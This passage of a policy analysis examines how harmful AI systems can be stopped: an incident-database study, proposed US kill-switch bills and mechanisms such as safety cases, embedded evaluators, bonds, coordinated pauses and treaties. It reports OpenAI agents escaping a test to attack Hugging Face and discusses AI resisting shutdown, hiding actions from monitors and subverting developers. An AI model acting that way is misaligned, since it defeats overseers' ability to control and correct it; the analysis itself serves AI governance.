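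### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that does harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his method, then removed another 187 because AI was not central to the harm, which left 1,213.

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez had fixed the questions beforehand. He resolved the models' disagreements using set rules, but decided disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself.

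In 972 incidents, or 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In the other 241, people and institutions stopped the system far more often than automatic controls did.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as the developer's withdrawal of the product | 76 | 32% |
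| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off in the system | 32 | 13% |

The 80 per cent figure covers all 972 incidents that nobody stopped, including 340 in which somebody could have stopped the system. The other 632, or 52 per cent of all 1,213 incidents, had no usable stop. In 506 of these, the technology to stop the system existed but the legal or institutional power to use it was missing, and the remaining 126 lacked the technology.

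A government agency can order a stop too late. Perez counts the American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX among stops by government agencies, but it came after two crashes had killed 346 people.

The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to become news. Suppose people stopped 500 dangerous systems in time and failed to stop another 500. If 10 per cent of the successes and 40 per cent of the failures were reported, the database would contain 50 stops and 200 failures. The failure rate would appear to be 80 per cent, when it was actually 50 per cent. Because of this bias, which Perez acknowledges, his result describes the reported incidents better than it describes AI in general.

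The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent on whether a stop was possible. Some agreement happens by chance, which researchers allow for with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On what stopped the system it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement. On whether a stop was possible it was only 0.32. Kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. But two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed his classification of five.

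The finding about missing legal powers depends heavily on Perez's decision to classify deepfakes and other harmful content spread through online platforms as a legal gap. He did so because the victims lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. But he accepts that reliably screening such content beforehand isn't technically feasible, so another researcher might have classified many of these cases as technical.

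Legal powers were also missing less often for agents, the systems that raise the greatest concern about loss of control. Where a usable stop was missing, the gap was legal in only 5 of the 35 cases involving agents, compared with 87 per cent of cases involving systems that don't act on their own. In the other 30 agent cases, someone would first have had to build a way to stop the system. Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agents, and only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about how to stop systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

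## Proposed shutdown laws

Several bills before Congress would give American officials the power to shut down AI systems, which they now lack. The most detailed, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

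### Which companies would need a switch

The bill covers a company that meets three conditions. First, the company operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, or a product built on such a system. Second, it offers the system to others, for example through a website or an API. Third, it and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

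Each company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them every year. It would have to consider requiring milder measures as well, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

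The list of abilities does not mention training, so a company might comply without being able to pause a training run. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so CISA would have to decide whether the term covers the copies that cloud partners run and the company's own internal use of the model.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers new models and those that a company uses only internally. On a narrow reading, a single system must meet all three conditions. On that reading, the bill could not have applied to Claude Fable 5 before 2027, because Anthropic released the model in June 2026 and it earned nothing in 2025. A model that never went on sale would never be covered. But the bill defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing, and uses sales and revenue to define a covered company. A company that qualifies through one successful product might therefore have the same duties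 for all its large systems, including new and internal ones.

CISA could settle this question when it updates the definitions, though a company might challenge a broad rule in court. The answer matters because developers know least about a model in its first months and often use their most capable models for their own research before releasing them.

### When the department could order a stop

The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident requires serious harm. The system must have done something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people must have died or the economic damage must have reached $100 million. The other kinds require no harm:

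- interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The department could therefore issue an order before anyone was hurt, provided the system had already misbehaved. The last category is very broad, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions and books the wrong flight has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

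By contrast, the discovery of a dangerous weakness would not be enough to trigger the bill's shutdown power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic. But in June, Amazon's researchers had only found a way round Fable 5's filters. Nobody claimed that the model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. If criminals had used the weakness, the bill would probably have applied only once they had killed 10 people or done $100 million of damage. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, says the switch is for an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event", but the bill gives the department no power to act on an imminent risk. The bill mentions "credible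 risk" only in describing the milder measures that CISA might require companies to be able to take.

Companies would have to obey an order to stop, but the bill says only that the department "may" order a response, even after an incident. American bank regulators, by contrast, must generally close a bank whose capital falls far enough. Some discretion is sensible because the bill's trigger is so broad that a duty to respond to every incident would require orders over mistakes as minor as booking the wrong flight. Congress could instead require a response to the gravest incidents and leave the rest to the department's judgement.

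An official could also easily hide a decision not to act, including one made in response to a company's pleas. The department must report to Congress when it issues an order, but not when it reviews an incident and decides against issuing one. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit.

An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test that a company must pass to resume. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the department decides. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company could wait up to seven days after the order for a first review. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. It must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users what to expect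 as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify compliance by inspection or other means. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken stop reversible and preserves evidence of what went wrong.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack would have counted

The draft text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The draft is therefore very unlikely to be a response to the attack, and its wording fits the facts poorly.

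The bill covers each of the four kinds of incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". OpenAI would have had a good argument that the bill did not apply. The department could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left any such environment when they reached another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might have relied on that phrase.

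Another obstacle is that one of the models involved was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers that model only on the broader reading. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale but had come out that year, so it has the same problem as Fable 5.

The reporting deadline would also have been too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so its report would have been due on 4 August. Hugging Face had ended the attack on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model on or soon after 29 July. The department could have acted sooner on OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July, and an inspection might have found the overlooked version earlier, but it could not have prevented the break-in. Moran's separate bill,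 the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report to the Commerce Department within seven days, which would still have been two weeks after this attack ended.

A good reason to exclude tests is that developers need to provoke bad behaviour to learn about it, and they might test less if any bad result could lead to a shutdown order. An exclusion limited to events that stay inside the test environment would protect this work without exempting an attack on another company.

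### What disobedience would cost

A company without a working switch, or one that failed to report an incident, could be fined up to $2 million a day. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. In both cases the department "may" impose the fine after notice and a hearing, and must consider the company's good faith and past record.

The fine is the same however much the system earns, so it deters the smallest companies the bill covers much more than it deters the largest.

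| Yearly revenue from the system | Revenue per day | Largest daily fine, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 14.6 |
| $2 billion | $5.5 million | 3.7 |
| $10 billion | $27.4 million | 0.7 |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 0.15 |

Revenue overstates the gain from continuing, because a company that stops a model also saves the cost of running it, but customers who leave during a stop may not come back. The possibility of a waiver weakens the fine further. If there is a 50% chance that the department imposes the fine and then a 50% chance that it waives the fine, a company should expect to pay only $5 million a day.

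The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply. Few executives would openly defy a judge, so a court order may be a better deterrent than the fine, but it takes longer. The bill contains no criminal penalties, whereas the June order to Anthropic threatened them.

The bill excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a flaw found in a drill, but it might also excuse a company whose switch failed in a real emergency and was repaired afterward.

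### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the companies would decide when to use it, according to Anews. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

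A developer knows its own system best and can usually stop it soonest, but it also has the most to lose from stopping it. In June, when OpenAI's staff first traced an alert to the test behind the Hugging Face attack, they could have ended the test but decided there was no need. A law that only required them to have a shutdown switch would not have changed that decision.

The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments also need a kill switch. A regulator might have to stop several companies at once, and currently has no infrastructure for doing so. ControlAI also worries that a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system could take hours or days to reach the right people there and persuade them to act.

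In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier proposal for a company-held shutdown switch. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and any modified versions the developer controlled, and had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in a written safety protocol. The bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's use of them for such a model.

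SB 1047 was broader than the AI Kill Switch Act in that it covered training and internal models and made the owners of the computers partly responsible for shutdowns. But each developer wrote its own conditions for a shutdown, as it does in a frontier safety framework, and no official could order one directly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did as much harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not require an off switch. He returned to the subject on 18 September 2026 with an executive order and an expert panel. A governor's order directs state agencies and a panel can only advise, so requiring private companies to keep an off switch, and fining those that don't, would normally take a new statute.

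The British government rejected an amendment that would have provided for shutting down AI systems at data centres. This approach has an advantage over both American bills, because a data centre can be disconnected whether or not the model inside it is on sale. However, disconnecting a data centre also cuts off its other customers, and it cannot stop copies of the model in other countries.

### Acting before an incident

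The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would allow officials to step in earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

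This power could address the dangers that the AI Kill Switch Act misses. It is aimed at development, so it could apply to a model still in training or one used only inside the company, and officials would not have to wait for the model to misbehave. But they would have to show that the risk was catastrophic and imminent, which is much harder than proving that an event recorded in a computer's logs took place. In June, for example, Anthropic and the government could not agree on how serious a known weakness was. The Frontier Act would also let the government license independent organisations to assess companies' practices, and their findings could provide evidence for an order.

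The table compares the proposals for which enough detail is public. The entry for the Frontier Act describes the version introduced in July.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Frontier Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | A covered incident outside testing | Loss of control, as the company sees it | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
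| Who orders the stop | The developer | Homeland Security | The company | The commerce secretary |
| What stops | Training, the model and modified versions | Accounts, inference or the whole system | An advanced model sold in the US | A company's AI development |
| Discretion | The developer's | The department "may" act | The company's | The secretary may act |
| Review | Attorney general can sue the developer | Petition to the department, then a federal court | Not reported | Not reported |
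| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% if repeated | Up to $20 million a day | Not reported | Civil or criminal |

None of the four obliges a public official to order a stop when a stated condition is met.

Two other proposals are less directly about shutdowns. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Under the act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines to help organisations discover and control the AI agents on their systems, including how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. This could speed up detection, which often takes longer than stopping the system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A ban would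 leave officials less discretion than any of the bills in the table, but somebody would still have to judge whether a system had reached that level.

### Objections to a legal kill switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. Among other objections, he thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack. The timeline of the Hugging Face attack supports his view. The department would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks, or a company that knows about a problem and refuses to act.

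Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. This can happen, but it is a stronger objection to a detailed safety standard than to a rule requiring a shutdown switch. If few organisations have tested whether they can shut down their agents, as the Kiteworks survey suggests, a legal minimum would probably improve current practice.

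He also worries that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, which American law does not bind. Reason compares this to commercial drones, where it blames America's weakness on years of approvals and paperwork. The AI Kill Switch Act, however, doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. Most of its costs would come from building and testing the switch, reporting incidents and losing business during an actual stop. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies able to monitor and shut down their agents will release them faster and win customers that rivals can't. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in the sponsors' announcement. But if the commercial advantage were that large, companies would hardly need a law to make them build the switch.

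Abuse of the power is a more serious worry. Thierer calls a government switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials misuse it, and thinks that trying to regulate content would raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an emergency switch over the internet, which failed partly because of fears about speech and about creating a single point of failure. Millions of people also get information from chatbots, and a president could be tempted to use a safety order against a company whose model gave unwelcome answers. Hackers might try to take over the switch too, although the bill leaves each company in control of its own system and only lets the department issue orders.

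The sponsors can reply that the government has already shut down a frontier model, using a law written for another purpose. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's analysis of the June order, describes enormous power without a coherent legal framework. Lieu wants officials to have "clear authority and process". His bill would provide a published trigger, a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and a way to challenge an order in court, none of which was clearly available to Anthropic in June. But the bill does not limit the use of export controls, so an official could still avoid its conditions by sending a company the kind of letter that Anthropic received. To prevent this, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls in this way.

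Rand Paul objected that Kennedy's bill covers too much. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligent AI first. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, he admitted that his bill was imperfect but thought it was necessary to get lawmakers off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

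The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers Paul's objection, because its cost and revenue conditions exclude almost every medical software company. But it could cover a search engine, which Paul also mentioned, if the search engine earned $500 million from a product built on a large model. During a shutdown, doctors would also lose any software that depended on a covered model. Newsom had made nearly the opposite complaint about SB 1047, which he thought covered too few models. A law that applied to more models but required less of the low-risk ones might answer both objections, though it would be harder to write.

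Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would give the order. But the act does not define "shut down", and its loss-of-control category covers both trivial mistakes and catastrophes. CISA could make both more precise in its rules, but it would have only 90 days, and companies would lobby it hard.

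### Where the bills stood in December

No federal shutdown law had passed by early December 2026. Some lawmakers wanted a kill switch, but Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was before the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended on 3 January. After that, he and Moran would have to reintroduce the bill.

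Lieu and Moran will be in a stronger position in the new Congress. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Moran became a co-chair of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, whose members plan to help write bills and investigate incidents quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

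Even with those majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes to make law. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and prefers companies to police themselves. He might still accept a bill like Lieu's, because it would give a department in his administration a power without requiring it to do anything.

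Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws with stronger protections and override only the weaker ones. It would also add audits of AI that helps to build its own successors, which a company may use only internally. She had not published a full text by late November, so it was unclear what would happen to the power to suspend development.

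## Ways to make a promise to stop binding

Congress has not passed a shutdown law, but a developer can bind itself in other ways, and its rivals or several governments can help. Each way changes some part of the earlier condition *q*(1 − *r*)*P* ≥ *G*, where *G* is what the developer gains by continuing when it should have stopped, *P* is the penalty, *q* is the chance that somebody imposes it, and *r* is the chance that they then waive it.

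Suppose *G* is 6, *P* is 12, and *q* and *r* are both 0.5. The expected penalty for breaking the promise is only 3, which is less than the gain of 6, so the developer carries on. To change that, somebody has to double the expected penalty or halve the gain.

### Approvals that lapse

A regulator or board could approve a training run for only 30 days at a time. This mainly lowers *r*. If stopping a run takes an order, a regulator can spare the company by doing nothing, and few people will notice. With an expiring approval, the regulator has to sign a renewal to let the run continue, and people can blame it if something then goes wrong.

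An expiry date can bind so strongly that it lets a few people stop something most want to continue. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, lost its authority to lend at the end of June 2015 because opponents in Congress had kept a renewal from coming to a vote. The bank made no new loans for five months, even though the House voted 313 to 118 in October to revive it.

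An approval that expires does little if the company can renew it itself or keep operating while a regulator considers the renewal, as the owner of Indian Point did. Expiry also doesn't switch off any computers, so unless the chips need a current licence to run, it works only if the developer expects a penalty for continuing.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to get a regulator to accept a safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI set out plans to use safety cases as a condition for continuing its frontier training runs.

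If a run may continue only with an accepted case, outsiders can easily tell when the developer has broken the rule, which raises *q*. The developer also has to prove the run is safe, so it gains nothing from weak evidence of danger.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, is checking four claims at OpenAI that illustrate what such a case might have to establish. The claims are that training did not reward OpenAI's models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

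The claims support each other only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose the first three leave a 10 per cent chance that a model would try to subvert its developer, and the fourth leaves a 20 per cent chance that nobody would notice. If the two risks are independent, the chance of undetected subversion is 2 per cent. But if a model that can fool the tests can also fool the monitors, the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

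A safety case can also become a formality, written to support a decision that people have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe after its many years of flying. A company that writes and accepts its own safety case faces the same temptation to assume safety when a costly training run is on hold until the case is accepted.

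### Evaluators inside the company

Nobody can penalise a developer for ignoring a trigger unless they know that the model has met it. Evaluators with access to a company's systems therefore raise *q*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much too early in development for tests of a finished model to have caught it. Such tests also reveal little about how a company monitors its models or responds to warnings.

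On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with what he called "employee-like access". One company has since done more than the other to carry out its promise.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic has therefore kept much of its promise,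 although it redacted parts of METR's October study.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter. Financial auditing shows the risk. Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron in 2000 for other services than for auditing, and it approved accounts that concealed the company's debts.

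OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

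This falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what they needed. His dismissal also gives him a reason to be critical.

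Neither company appears to have given evaluators the power to stop a run. If METR reported that a trigger had been met, the penalty would still depend on how staff, customers and governments reacted. The companies also choose their evaluators and could decline to renew an agreement after an unwelcome report.

### Bonds, insurance and liability

A developer could post a bond with an outside body and lose it by continuing after a trigger. A bond raises *P* and probably lowers *r*, because the holder doesn't have to collect the money from a company that may go to court. The bond has to be large enough to outweigh the revenue from continuing. A model earning $10 billion a year brings in about $820 million in 30 days. If the developer thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of losing the bond, the bond would have to be about $3.3 billion. If it thinks the chance is 90 per cent, about $910 million is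 enough. Setting the bond as a number of days' revenue would keep it from becoming trivial as the company grows.

American coal companies must post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine, but regulators let some of them back the bonds with only their own financial strength, which makes the bond just another promise. Three of the largest companies had more than $2 billion of these obligations when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

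Insurers can make a promise to stop more credible by charging more for careless work or refusing to cover it. American boiler insurers began inspecting customers' boilers in the nineteenth century because they would have to pay for explosions. An AI insurer could similarly require a tested shutdown procedure. But if the policy also covers the developer's penalty for failing to stop, it reduces the *P* the developer faces. The policy should therefore exclude harm the developer causes by knowingly continuing after a trigger.

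Legal liability needs no prior agreement, but courts usually act after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If the state wins, other developers will have reason to expect a larger penalty. But a company worth $1.3 trillion that did $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 13 per cent of it, and its shareholders would bear none of the rest.

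### Boards, trusts and contracts

A developer can give the decision to stop to directors or trustees who own no shares and would gain less from continuing. Those directors or trustees still need the support of employees. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and five days later the company announced his return. The board had the legal power to act, but enforcing its decision might have destroyed the company.

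Shareholders may also be able to change the rules. When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A board or trust will bind the company better if its powers are hard to change, it has its own source of information, and staff know beforehand what would lead it to order a stop.

A developer's contracts could entitle customers to refunds if it keeps running a model after a trigger. As Schelling suggested, it is harder to buy off everyone entitled to a penalty when there are many of them. But customers who depend on the model may prefer continued service to a refund, so most might waive their claims.

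A cloud provider could agree to cut off a training run when a named auditor certifies that a trigger has been met. The developer then could not continue the run merely by ignoring the auditor. But the provider also loses money during a stop and may own shares in the developer, so the contract should make the provider liable if it fails to act.

Computing contracts can also make stopping more expensive. A developer that owed $36.5 billion a year for computers would pay $3 billion during a 30-day pause, even if the computers were idle. A clause suspending these payments during a certified stop would reduce *G*. The provider would want a higher price in return, but the developer would pay it before the emergency, when a stop still looked unlikely.

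These devices can work in combination even when each is too weak alone. The table varies the figures for the developer that expects to lose 3 and gain 6.

| Device | *q* | *r* | *P* | Expected penalty | *G* | Reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Approval that lapses | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | 5.4 | 6 | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | 0.9 | 0.5 | 12 | 5.4 | 6 | No |
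| Lapsing approval and evaluators | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12 | 9.7 | 6 | Yes |
| Bond that doubles the penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 6 | 6 | Just enough |
| Suspended computing payments | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Rivals stop too | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

### Coordinated pausing

Rivals can reduce each other's gain from continuing by agreeing to stop together. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the research centre GovAI, sets out a scheme in five steps:

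1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work.
4. The developer contains and studies the model, then adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold.

The pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research, and developers would restrict access to similar models already on the market. Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing, so that work on a model can't resume just because it barely passes the test it failed. They don't specify which models count as similar, although rivals would probably dispute this most.

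Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give the same auditor authority over all of them, or obey a law. The contract would impose fines, but a developer might prefer to pay them rather than pause. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible, because every developer would face the same tests and need the auditor's permission to resume.

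False alarms become more common when one company's result requires every company to pause. If each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 23 per cent. Alaga and Schuett warn that if companies use different auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might try to trigger a pause so that it can catch up.

An agreement to pause may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition. Companies that jointly delay their products leave customers with fewer choices, and a good motive may not excuse this. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

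It is uncertain whether separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem. Alaga and Schuett imagine that they would, but stress that they are not antitrust experts. In 2015 an American appeals court found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers through its separate contracts with them. A pause based on published safety tests is very different from fixing prices, but company lawyers would want more assurance than that before signing. The safest solution is a law that permits or requires narrowly defined pauses. The US Justice Department can also say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, but this wouldn't prevent customers from suing.

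### Pledges that depend on others

Researchers could make a similar agreement without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, suggests that employees promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every leading company do the same. A website would verify the signatories and publish each company's total without naming the company. The site would reveal the researchers' names only once every company reached the required number.

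A researcher who signs doesn't have to walk out alone, and the company can't easily train a model without its specialists. But nothing forces signatories to keep their word, and many would risk their jobs. Foreign staff in the United States could also lose their visas if they didn't find another sponsor within 60 days. The condition is also hard to meet, because all seven listed companies, two of them Chinese, must reach the required number. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of reaching it, the chance that all seven would do so is 8 per cent. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the pledge easier to trigger, but some rivals could then continue.

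The proposal's author has not launched it. Governments could still learn from a public count how many researchers would accept a personal loss to slow development, which is stronger evidence than a signature on an ordinary letter.

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* put public pressure on companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A company that has called for slower development looks worse if it speeds up, so an endorsement slightly raises *P*. But nobody can fine a company for going against the letter. Amodei's September essay went further by committing Anthropic to outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. His other two steps, coordinating the pace of development within the industry and then between countries, could reduce *G* much more than evaluators can, but Anthropic can't carry them out alone.

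### Treaties and breakout time

A treaty could stop companies in several countries at once, which would reduce each government's fear of falling behind. It would need inspectors, because a government that secretly continued could gain a large lead.

One proposal from September 2026 borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two or three months to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Limits on its centrifuges and uranium stocks extended this to about a year, giving other countries time to detect a violation and respond. An AI treaty would similarly set its limit by how long a skilled team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. The proposal recommends a margin of at least two or three years, because the estimate could be badly wrong, and tightening the limit if research leaks or someone releases a stronger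 model.

Inspectors could track the most advanced chips because one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines needed to print their finest patterns. But many chips are already in use, and AI, unlike uranium, can speed up its own development. If dangerous models are 24 months away at today's pace, a team that works three times as fast by using the best permitted models would need only eight months. If inspectors took five months to notice and governments took four to act, they would be a month too late. To leave enough time, a treaty might have to limit chips as well or require countries to delete some existing models. It could not recall open-weight models, so anyone who cheated could start with at least the abilities of those models.

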